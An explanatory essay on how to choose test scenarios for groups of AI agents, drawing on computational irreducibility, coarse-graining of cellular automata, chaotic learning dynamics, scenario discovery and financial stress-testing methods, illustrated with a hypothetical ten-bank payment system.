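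### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau defined emergence in a way close to Wolfram's idea in his 1997 paper *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. This definition requires no new forces at the larger scale. Earlier British philosophers believed in such forces, but Zwirn writes that nobody defends that position today.

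A standard illustration is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that John Conway invented in 1970. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives if it has two or three. One arrangement of cells, the glider gun, sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps. Neither the gun nor the moving shape appears in the two rules, and Zwirn argues that we can discover what the arrangement does only by running it.

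A group's failure can be emergent without being weakly emergent. In the ten-agent example, anyone who knows the rules can work out without a simulation that payments fail when six agents withhold. But it may take a simulation to find out whether six agents will ever end up withholding after a morning of reacting to one another.

Zwirn divides emergence into an objective part, the lack of a shortcut for predicting the behaviour, and a subjective part, the surprise. A glider gun would not surprise a being that could run thousands of steps of the Game of Life in its head. A tester with a simulator is in a similar position, but only for the scenarios they run.

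### Chaos and finite systems

Chaos is a different obstacle to prediction. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow quickly, so a forecaster would need impossibly precise measurements. The logistic map, for example, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Small differences double at each step on average, so an error of one in a million can grow to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps.

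Yet this chaotic system has a shortcut. If the starting value is x₀, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), which can be calculated without the steps in between. The difficulty is measuring x₀ precisely enough. With Rule 110, the observer knows the starting row exactly, and the difficulty is the amount of calculation. Testers need to vary each scenario slightly and run it again if the system is chaotic, and need more computing time if it is irreducible.

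The strict definition of computational irreducibility also doesn't apply to finite systems. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any single finite result is one that prints it. If a fixed rule determines each joint state of the ten banks from the one before, the group must return to an earlier joint state within 1,048,576 steps, and from then on it repeats. A run of that length from a given starting state therefore shows whether six agents will ever withhold at the same time.

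A system this small even has a general shortcut. The tester first makes a table listing the next joint state for each of the 1,048,576 joint states. Applying that table twice to every state gives a table for two steps ahead, and applying the new table twice gives one for four steps. After thirty rounds, which take about 31 million double look-ups in total, the table gives the joint state about a billion steps ahead for every possible start.

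Agents that remember their last five states have about 10³⁰ joint states, too many for anyone to build such a table. The sceptic therefore has to rely on a weaker, practical claim, that nobody knows a feasible shortcut for groups of this size. Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so one starting point can lead to many outcomes, and a shortcut for these agents would have to give the probability of each outcome.

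### The argument against scenario testing

The sceptic's argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Groups of AI agents are computationally irreducible.
2. No method finds the outcome of an irreducible process without in effect running it.
3. So runs of some scenarios reveal nothing about scenarios that nobody has run.
4. So a finite scenario set is uninformative about the rest of the space.

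Nobody has proved the first premise, that the behaviour is computationally irreducible, even for Rule 30. It is false for some groups, such as the populations of language models playing the naming game, whose behaviour researchers predicted from a table of 1,365 probabilities. A group of agents that can write and run programs could in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited memory. That would make the group a universal computer, like a laptop, but it would not show that its everyday behaviour is impossible to predict without simulating every step.

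Experiments cannot easily settle whether a system is computationally irreducible. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) used software that predicts number sequences to try to get the output of every Turing machine with three or four states and two symbols faster than by running it. Such a test can find a shortcut, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

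The second premise is true by definition, and it favours testing because a test is itself a run. If no theory can replace running the agents, simulation is the only way to learn in advance what they will do. Irreducibility also does not limit how fast the computer runs, so a simulator that completes a day of payments in one second gives the result long before the real day ends. The advantage is smaller with language-model agents, because the simulation has to run the same models and saves only the time they would have spent waiting.

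The conclusion in the third line does not follow. Irreducibility is about how much work it takes to get from the start of one run to its end, but the sceptic needs a claim about how runs from different starts compare. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a system that illustrates the difference in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each cell contains a letter, which follows Rule 110, and a digit, which follows Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so every block of ones loses a cell at each end at every step.

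Suppose that the system fails if any digit is still 1 after 100 steps. This happens exactly when the starting row contains at least 201 consecutive ones, so the tester can identify every start that will fail without running any of them, even though the full system is at least as hard to predict as Rule 110. Conversely, the ten-agent example has a very simple rule, but a test with five agents withholding does not show what happens when six withhold.

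Langton's ant is a better example for the sceptic. The ant is an imaginary creature on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. Zwirn reports that its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. The ant then repeats a 104-step pattern for ever, which takes it away in a straight line. Nobody has proved this from the rules. A tester who stopped after 9,000 steps would have had no warning of the change.

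This is a reason for testers of AI agents to make each run last as long as the real system will operate without a reset. Even if the ten banks' payment system clears its queue every night, agents that remember the previous day can carry a slow change into the next, and a series of separate one-day runs would miss it.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments

Testers usually want to know an aggregate, such as the number of agents that withhold, rather than the exact state of every agent. Sornette and Osorio give the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure, volume and temperature of the air obey a simple law. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with a less detailed one that follows its own rules.

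*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes in full how Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into groups of N cells, then ran the original rule for N steps on every possible arrangement of three neighbouring groups to find what the middle group would become. To get a coarser description, they merged some of the group's possible states.

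A merger is acceptable only if the simpler description has a consistent rule of its own, so two arrangements that look the same after merging must also produce results that look the same after merging. Simplifying the starting row and then running the simple rule then gives the same answer as running the original rule and simplifying the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, for every starting row.

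For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld applied the method to Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They divided its cells into groups of three and called a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. The fine detail of Rule 146 remains complicated, but its large black regions decay predictably.

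Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld described each pair of cells as empty, half full or full. These three values follow their own rule, which shows where the traffic jams are without tracking individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse-grainings in two ways. For groups of up to four cells, they tried every way of merging the states into two classes. They also tried merging just two states and then making any further mergers needed for consistency, stopping when the rule was consistent or only one state was left. Together, the two methods worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these 16 rules truly resisted coarse-graining or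 the search needed more computing power, but they suspected the latter.

The high success rate surprised them. With groups of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the rules, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen automata with four colours. They attribute this to the rule for large groups being far from random. For groups of four cells, the rule has 4,096 entries, all derived from the original table of eight, so it contains many regularities. They conjecture that almost all cellular automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, but their evidence is experimental and they do not claim a proof.

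### What happened to Rule 110

Israeli and Goldenfeld had less success with Rule 110. With groups of six cells, they could reduce the 64 possible states only to 63. With groups of twelve, they eliminated 1,131 of 4,096 states, or 28%. These mergers removed only differences that have no lasting effect, and the reduced system was as complex as the original.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a completely predictable description of Rule 110, though they call it trivial. The pattern 01010 can be present in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If we call a group of five cells black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every group is white from the first coarse step onwards. This description is exact, but an observer learns from it only that one pattern never comes back.

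Another universal automaton, designed by Albert and Culik with 14 states per cell, gave a more useful result. They had left part of the rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their state in the remaining cases. The completed automaton has a coarse-graining with four states that never change. This coarse-graining tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them.

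In their shorter paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld call Rule 110 the only elementary automaton proved to be irreducible, but Zwirn and Delahaye list it only as a candidate because they define irreducibility differently. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in their longer paper that they use a weak definition, under which irreducibility is equivalent to undecidability. The experiments therefore show that a system can have predictable features even when some questions about it are undecidable. The example with letters and digits extends this to systems that are irreducible in the stricter sense, if any exist, because such a system could replace Rule 110.

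### Finding the right description

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any description that worked, with no particular question in mind. They conclude that the available descriptions depend on the system, and that the choice among them depends on the observer's interests. A tester, however, starts with a question, such as whether six agents will withhold, and needs to know whether any available description answers it.

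One possible coarse description of the ten banks is the number of agents withholding payment. Suppose that each agent withholds in the next round if at least four others are withholding now, and pays otherwise. If three or fewer are withholding, none will withhold in the next round. If exactly four are, each of those four sees only three others withholding and starts to pay, but the other six see four and start to withhold, so payments fail. If five or more are withholding, all ten will withhold in the next round. The current number determines the next one, so the tester needs only eleven scenarios, one for each number from zero to ten.

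The number of banks withholding may no longer be enough to predict the result if one agent follows a different rule. Suppose that bank 1's agent withholds only if bank 2 is withholding, and ignores the other banks. If banks 2, 3, 4 and 5 are withholding, then bank 1 and banks 6 to 10 will withhold in the next round, which makes six, and payments fail. If banks 3, 4, 5 and 6 are withholding instead, then banks 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10 will withhold, which makes five, and payments go through. Four banks were withholding at the start in both cases, so the tester also has to track banks 1 and 2 separately.

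Testers can look for this problem by running the system from several starting states that share the same coarse description. If the results differ by more than the agents' ordinary randomness can explain, the description has left out something that matters. If the results agree, the tester has some evidence for the description, but not the exact proof that Israeli and Goldenfeld had for cellular automata.

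The sceptic can reply that the right description may be unknown before the failure. Searching for it also runs into combinatorial explosion. A group of N cells has 2ᴺ states, and there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 ways to label these states with two classes if both classes are used. That gives 65,534 labellings for four cells and about 4.3 billion for five, which is why Israeli and Goldenfeld stopped their complete search at four. For the million joint states of the ten banks, the number of labellings has more than 315,000 digits.

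Sornette and Osorio accept part of this reply. They write that the challenge is to find how to coarse-grain a system and which level of description is best. A follow-up by Zwirn, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites work by Reisinger and others in which irreducibility, the lack of a shortcut, seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

However, the tester doesn't need a complete coarse description to answer a statistical question. Rule 30, one of the 16 rules that resisted coarse-graining, is an example. If a coin flip decides the colour of each cell in the starting row, we can tell without running the automaton that the chance of a given cell being black after a million steps is exactly one half.

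This is because Rule 30 gives each cell the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. After n steps, a cell therefore has the starting colour of the cell n places to its left, either kept or reversed depending on the starting colours of cells further to the right. The coin flip that set the leftmost colour was independent of the others, so the result is still black half the time. This proof relies on Rule 30 always keeping or reversing the left neighbour's colour. For processes without such a feature, a tester can estimate the probability from a random sample of starts, whether or not the process is irreducible.

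### Agents that keep learning

If agents adapt to one another, their behaviour may never settle down. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, simulated pairs of players repeatedly playing games with many possible moves and payoffs that were drawn at random and then fixed. Each player became more likely to choose moves that would have earned high payoffs in the past, and gradually forgot old results.

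When the players forgot quickly, their strategies settled into a single stable pattern. When they had long memories and one player's gain tended to be the other's loss, the strategies often moved chaotically and never settled. When players with long memories had more closely aligned interests, their strategies usually settled into one of many stable patterns, depending on where they started.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended this to larger groups in *The Prevalence of Chaotic Dynamics in Games with Many Players*. For games with many possible moves, they calculated the range of learning conditions under which play settles into a stable pattern, and found that it shrinks towards zero as the number of players increases. They concluded that play that never settles, including chaos, is likely to be normal in complicated games with many players.

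This is stronger evidence for the sceptic than the cellular automata are, because it concerns agents that learn from one another. It suggests a tester who runs each scenario once may see only one of many possible outcomes. A small difference in one bank's morning payments could lead the ten agents to a different pattern of delays by the afternoon. The tester would have to run the scenario repeatedly with slight variations and report the range of outcomes.

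The same studies also show that some features of chaotic groups can be predicted reliably. The researchers could not predict the players' strategies far ahead, but they could predict whether strategies would typically settle. They needed only a few quantities, such as the players' memory, how their payoffs were related, and the number of players. They made these predictions by averaging over many random games, so the predictions may be wrong for a particular game with a special structure. Real payment systems have such a structure, since every bank saves cash by waiting for the others to pay first. The players also followed a simple learning formula, and language-model agents may not learn that way.

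Herding may be easier to predict than the rest of a market's behaviour. Sornette cites studies of artificial markets and real price records that found "pockets of predictability". The agents' actions were unpredictable most of the time, but in some periods their collective course was already determined. If the same is true of groups of AI agents, the moments when they all act alike could be among the easier ones to predict. This would need testing, since the agents in the artificial markets were very simple.

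### Recent claims about AI

Since 2025, several researchers have applied undecidability and irreducibility to AI. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) that AI with general intelligence can never be fully aligned with human values. The senior author is Hector Zenil, who led the earlier attempt to outrun small Turing machines. The work has since appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*.

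Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that a generally intelligent system must be universal. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can express true statements that it cannot prove. They infer that a generally intelligent AI will meet questions it can settle only by rules of thumb or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. They argue that adding a second system to control the first does not help, because the second is also incomplete. They accept that a system with more limited mathematics could be predictable, but say that it would not be generally intelligent.

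Even if one accepts the argument, it does not show that any particular safety property is unpredictable. A universal computer without a network connection cannot send a payment, however complicated its calculations are. According to the university's summary, the mathematics rules out perfect, guaranteed alignment. The argument does not affect the much weaker claim of a tester who reports that fewer than one run in a thousand fails.

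Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue that it is undecidable whether an AI agent converges, meaning that its outputs for all inputs eventually become stable as the agent changes. That question has no time limit and covers every possible input. The operator of a payment system can instead ask whether six agents will withhold payments before the system closes at six o'clock, and can simulate the day to answer this for each scenario they run.

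As a remedy, they propose a diverse population of AI systems that keep one another in check. They state that the probability of all the agents adopting harmful behaviour at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This is itself a prediction about supposedly irreducible agents, and it is correct only if the agents fail independently. They may fail together if they receive the same news or run on the same model.

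Their experiments do not test irreducibility. The researchers had language models debate controversial topics. A human provoked the commercial models, while two deliberately subversive models provoked the openly available ones. The commercial models' comments formed at most about five clusters of opinion on a topic, and the open models' comments formed more than twelve. The researchers suggest that the two subversive models may account for much of this difference, so it is little evidence about open models in general. They also draw conclusions about how such models behave from a small number of debates, and anyone who accepts the sceptic's third step would have to reject that inference.

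Azadi (2025) claims more broadly, in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, that questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. Azadi defines irreducibility by the length of the shortest description of a system's behaviour. Zwirn and Delahaye had considered and rejected such a definition because it would count as irreducible an automaton that merely adds one black cell to each end of a block at every step. An undecidability proof also has to assume unlimited memory or time, and a payment agent with a fixed memory and a closing time has neither.

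Rice's theorem, a standard result from the 1950s, states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving the property for one program, or from building a system so that the proof is easy. For example, the safeguard that releases a payment whenever a sixth agent tries to withhold is easy to prove correct because it works whatever the agents decide.

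## How can a small scenario set be chosen when full coverage is impossible?

Testers can prove properties of a fixed safeguard, but they can prove very little about a group of agents. To learn anything else they have to run the agents, and they may be able to run only a few scenarios.

The best scenarios to choose depend on the aim of the test. Suppose a tester of the ten banks can run only four scenarios. To learn whether payments can fail at all, the tester should include the scenario in which all ten agents withhold. To find how many agents must withhold before payments fail, the tester should start with five and halve the remaining range after each result. To estimate how often payments fail in real use, the tester should draw days at random from the payment system's log, though four days would be far too few. A tester who wants to prepare the banks' staff would pick four crises that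 are as different from one another as possible.

### Striking out combinations that cannot occur

General morphological analysis starts from a parameter model and removes the combinations that make no sense. Fritz Zwicky founded the method and did it by hand. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes the modern version. People who know the system list its factors and values, then decide whether each pair of values from different factors can occur together. A computer deletes every combination that contains a rejected pair.

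Checking pairs of values is much less work than checking full combinations. One of Ritchey's models describes how well Swedish rescue services are prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. Its five factors have three or four values each, which makes 768 combinations but only 144 pairs.

For the ten banks, a group of experts might describe a day's outside conditions like this:

| News about the banks | Payment volume | Connections | Emergency lending |
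|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | All banks online | Closed |
| Rumour about one bank | Normal | One bank offline | Open |
| One bank has failed | High | Five banks offline | |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations and 45 pairs. Suppose the experts reject three pairs. A failure cannot occur with all banks online, because a failed bank's agent is switched off. Open lending cannot occur with no news, because the central bank lends only in response to trouble. The experts also reason that payment volume cannot be high with half the banks offline. Excluding these pairs leaves 34 combinations.

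The last decision is a mistake. Payments pile up during an outage, and the five banks still online could face a record number of requests. By rejecting that one pair, the experts deleted five real combinations that may be among the most dangerous.

Ritchey also warns against rejecting a pair for a reason that depends on a third factor. For example, the central bank might open lending because a bank has failed and gone offline, or because of a rumour while all ten banks are online. If the experts considered only the first case, they would wrongly reject the pairing of open lending with all banks online, deleting three more real combinations.

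Some of Ritchey's advice suits planners better than testers. He lets a group reject pairs that are possible but undesirable. The fire chiefs who worked on the rescue model rejected the combination of specialised equipment and inadequate training because it would be bad policy, although they said it was fully possible. A tester looking for failures should keep such pairs, since people and agents do not always follow good policy. Ritchey also merges neighbouring values when the group has given them the same judgement in every pair. Having five agents withhold payments is as compatible with any news and any payment volume as having six do so, so this rule would merge the two values and hide the point at which payments fail.

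In most of Ritchey's models, between 1% and 10% of the combinations remain. At that rate, a million combinations would still leave at least 10,000, so the tester of a large system needs another method to choose among them.

### Spreading scenarios evenly

A space-filling design spreads a fixed number of scenarios as evenly as possible over the ranges of the factors. The best-known type is the Latin hypercube. For five scenarios, the tester divides each factor's range into five equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. If the factors are payment volume and the banks' cash reserves, the five scenarios could combine volume slices 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with reserve slices 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, respectively.

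Software usually shuffles the order at random, which can leave some combinations untested. If volume and reserves both ran from 1 to 5 in order, they would rise together, and no scenario would combine high volume with low reserves. Testers therefore often generate many shuffles and keep the one whose two closest scenarios are furthest apart.

A hundred scenarios chosen in this way test a hundred levels of every factor, whether there are two factors or two hundred. This works well when one factor is enough to cause a failure, but it covers combinations of many factors poorly. Suppose each scenario is a good guide to any case that differs from it by at most a tenth of each factor's range. With two factors, one scenario represents 20% × 20% = 4% of the space, and 25 scenarios could represent all of it. With ten factors, one scenario represents about a ten-millionth of the space, and the tester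 would need nearly ten million.

Spacing scenarios evenly also does little to find threshold failures. Suppose each agent has a reluctance to pay between 0 and 1 and withholds payment when its reluctance is above 0.75. Any single scenario in a randomly shuffled Latin hypercube is equally likely to fall anywhere in this space, so on average the same share of scenarios fail as in a random sample. That share is about 2% for the ten banks and almost zero for 100 banks with a threshold of 60.

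### Working back from the failures

In scenario discovery, the tester runs a model many times before choosing scenarios, then searches for simple conditions shared by most of the runs that ended badly. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 2000s for planning under deep uncertainty, where nobody agrees on how likely different futures are.

ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the steps. The analyst varies all the uncertain inputs of a simulation, labels each run as of interest or not, and gives the results to an algorithm, most often the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). PRIM begins with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, choosing the slice whose removal most improves the concentration of bad runs inside. It then checks whether putting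 any slices back would help. The final box is a short list of limits, such as "payment volume above this level and reserves below that one". Practitioners call the box itself a scenario, though it contains many scenarios in the ordinary sense.

In a 2010 article, Bryant and Lempert introduced many analysts to the standard measures of a box's quality. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their data. Bryant and Lempert had run an energy model 882 times, varying nine uncertain factors, and 89 runs were of interest. The tutorial's final box limits only three of the factors: biomass is scarce, its fallback price is high, and demand responds weakly to prices. The box contains 95 runs, 68 of them of interest.

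In scenario discovery, coverage is the share of all bad runs that lie inside the box, here 68/89 = 76%. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are bad, here 68/95 = 72%. Raising one usually lowers the other. PRIM had first produced a box of 45 runs, all of them bad, but that box left out about half of the 89 bad runs and needed limits on six factors. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that PRIM maximizes only density and leaves coverage and simplicity to be dealt with afterwards.

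This coverage is a fraction of the failures the tester has already seen, whereas t-way coverage is a fraction of the value combinations that could be tested. A tester who ran ten scenarios and saw one failure could draw a box around that failure and truthfully report 100% coverage.

The method needs many failures. In the energy model, about one run in ten was of interest. If only one run in a million failed, 882 runs would almost certainly contain no failures, and there would be nothing to draw a box around. Some failures may also fit no simple description. The tutorial's first box accounted for 68 of the runs of interest, but PRIM could not find an acceptable second box for the remaining 21.

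For the ten banks, success depends on which factors the tester chooses. Payments fail when any six agents withhold, and there are 210 ways to choose six agents. If the factors are the ten agents' states, a box that requires six particular agents to withhold has a density of 100% but a coverage of only 1.2%. If the tester adds the number of agents withholding as a factor, a box with the single limit "six or more" has a density and a coverage of 100%.

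An algorithm could in principle find such a sum itself by drawing boundaries that slant across several factors at once. Ter Horst and colleagues tested one such algorithm on artificial data where they knew the right answer. It did not outperform PRIM or CART (an established method that repeatedly splits the data in two), so a tester still does better to think of the right factor beforehand.

### Sets that are both diverse and revealing

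A box may contain thousands of possible scenarios. A tester who picks four from the middle will get four versions of the same failure, but picking four only because they are very different may produce no failures. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) proposes an optimisation method for choosing scenarios that expose the weaknesses of a proposed policy and together cover a wide range of futures.

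The ten-bank example shows why diversity alone is not enough. One simple way to measure how much two scenarios differ is to count the agents whose states differ. By this measure, the four scenarios in which all ten agents share a state are no more diverse than the four staggered ones that never bring payments down. The two sets also have equal t-way coverage. To tell the two sets apart, the tester has to run the scenarios or know something about how the system fails.

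Diversity is still worth checking, because experts who write scenarios by hand tend to stay close to business as usual. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, by Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, found that the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were not as diverse as they could have been. Carlsen and Talebian later found fairly good diversity in several scenario sets, but raised the concern that enlarging a set can add redundancy as well as range.

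### Severe but plausible shocks

Financial supervisors usually ask for stress scenarios that are severe but plausible. *Systematic Scenario Selection* (Flood and Korenko, 2013), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, turns this criterion into a calculation. It assumes that the supervisor must choose the scenarios once, before seeing what each bank owns, and give every bank the same ones.

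The method starts with a statistical estimate of how the risk factors vary together. For instance, short-term and long-term interest rates usually rise and fall together, so a large rise in both is more plausible than a large rise in one and an equal fall in the other. Flood and Korenko assume that equally likely combinations form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two factors. The supervisor chooses an ellipsoid far enough from normal conditions to count as severe. The algorithm then shifts, rotates and stretches the ellipsoid into a sphere, places a regular grid of points on the sphere, and reverses the transformation to turn the points into scenarios.

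Working with the ellipsoid avoids the corners of the box formed by the factors' full ranges, where many factors are extreme at once. A space-filling design over the whole box would place more of its scenarios toward these corners as the number of factors grows. With three independent factors, the largest sphere that fits in the box fills about 52% of it. With six factors it fills 8%, and with ten it fills 0.25%, so nearly all of an evenly spread set of ten-factor scenarios would fall outside the sphere.

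The grid is still expensive. Each factor can be up or down, so reaching every corner takes at least 2ᵈ scenarios for d factors. A finer grid, with m points along each edge of the cube that encloses the sphere, also has points along the edges and on the flat faces between them:

N = 2ᵈ + d·2ᵈ⁻¹(m − 2) + d(d − 1)·2ᵈ⁻³(m − 2)²

| Factors | Corners only | Three points per edge | Ten points per edge |
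|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 488 |
| 6 | 64 | 496 | 16,960 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17,664 | 779,264 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 61 million | 3.3 billion |

Flood and Korenko generated the 779,264 scenarios on a laptop in less than two seconds, but running them can take much longer. If each took an hour, as a simulation with language-model agents might, running the 1,024 corner scenarios one after another would take about six weeks, and running all 779,264 would take 89 years.

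Adding factors can also make the worst case more severe, even when the factors are irrelevant. Flood and Korenko cite Thomas Breuer's finding that this happens if a supervisor fixes the probability that the ellipsoid contains. For a normal distribution, a range that contains 99% of outcomes extends 2.6 standard deviations from the average with one factor, but 4.8 with ten. A supervisor who added nine irrelevant factors could therefore subject the one that matters to a much larger shock. Breuer's remedy is to fix the distance from normal conditions instead of the probability.

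That remedy also makes the change in each factor smaller in the corner scenarios. With ten independent factors and a fixed distance of three standard deviations, a corner scenario moves each factor by only 3/√10, or about 0.95 standard deviations, so no scenario contains a large change in any one factor. Flood and Korenko offer an extension that adds an upward and a downward shock to each factor alone, which takes only 20 more scenarios.

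Flood and Korenko also recognise that the most extreme scenario is not always the most harmful. Some combinations of financial options lose money when prices move a little but not when they move a lot. The ten banks have the same problem, because the emergency rule releases all payments once eight agents withhold. For such cases, Flood and Korenko move the grid points to varying depths inside the ellipsoid so that the set includes moderate shocks.

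Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, define a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the one with the largest loss. This suits a bank that can calculate its own losses, but not a supervisor who cannot see them. Pritsker (2017), in *Choosing Stress Scenarios for Systemic Risk Through Dimension Reduction*, points out that scenarios built around individual banks' weaknesses can leave the banks exposed to one they share. He instead looks for a few underlying causes that drive many variables. If three such causes explained most of the variation in ten factors, a supervisor would need 8 corner scenarios instead of 1,024.

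All these calculations estimate plausibility from past data. Flood and Korenko note that the 2008 market collapse involved feedback and structural breaks that people could easily have dismissed as implausible beforehand. They recommend including shocks modelled on that period alongside shocks from calmer times, but nobody has comparable records of a crisis among payment agents.

### What may a tester claim after the set has been passed?

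Suppose the ten banks' agents pass every scenario that one of these methods produced. The tester can then make a different claim for each method:

| Method | What a pass supports | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis, with every remaining combination run | No failure appeared in any listed combination that the experts judged possible | Every rejection was correct |
| Latin hypercube | Failures probably do not fill a large part of the space | The factors' ranges include the conditions that matter |
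| Scenario discovery, repeated after a repair | The system now passes where it used to fail | The repair has not moved the failure elsewhere |
| Flood and Korenko's grid | The system withstood shocks of the chosen severity in many directions | Past data are a good guide, and no failure lies between the grid points |

Only a sample from the operational distribution would support a claim about how often payments fail in real use.

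Unlike the other methods, scenario discovery can start only after some failures have been found. It is most useful to a tester after a repair. The operator can rerun a few scenarios from inside the old box to check that the repair works. The operator also has to rerun the original sample, because a new rule for releasing payments might prevent one failure and cause another.

The method of Breuer and colleagues can support the broadest claim. If the search finds the worst plausible scenario and the system survives it, the system would also survive every other plausible scenario. An analyst who has a formula for a portfolio's losses can sometimes be sure of having found the worst case, but there is no such formula for language-model agents, so a search that finds no failure may have stopped too early. Pritsker makes a similarly broad but conditional claim that if banks are well capitalised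 against his scenarios and the underlying causes have been identified correctly, the risk of many banks failing together is low.

### Using these methods on AI agents

Ter Horst and colleagues (2026) list health systems, climate adaptation, tourism and logistics among the applications of scenario discovery, but they don't mention groups of AI agents. The method could also be applied to such groups, because it requires only a model's inputs and outputs.

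Running time is a more serious obstacle, because language-model agents behave differently from run to run and each scenario needs repeating. Running 882 scenarios 20 times each, at five minutes a run, would take about two months on one machine. The tester could reduce this by first using simple fixed-rule agents to find the regions where they fail, and then running the language-model agents on a few scenarios inside and just outside each region.

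This shortcut works only if the simple agents fail in roughly the same places as the real ones. A rule-following agent would not misread an odd phrase in a market bulletin as a language-model agent might, so the tester should also run the language-model agents on some randomly chosen scenarios. Project Logos is to compare the two kinds of agent in its simulated market, and the results could indicate how far testers can trust the simple agents.
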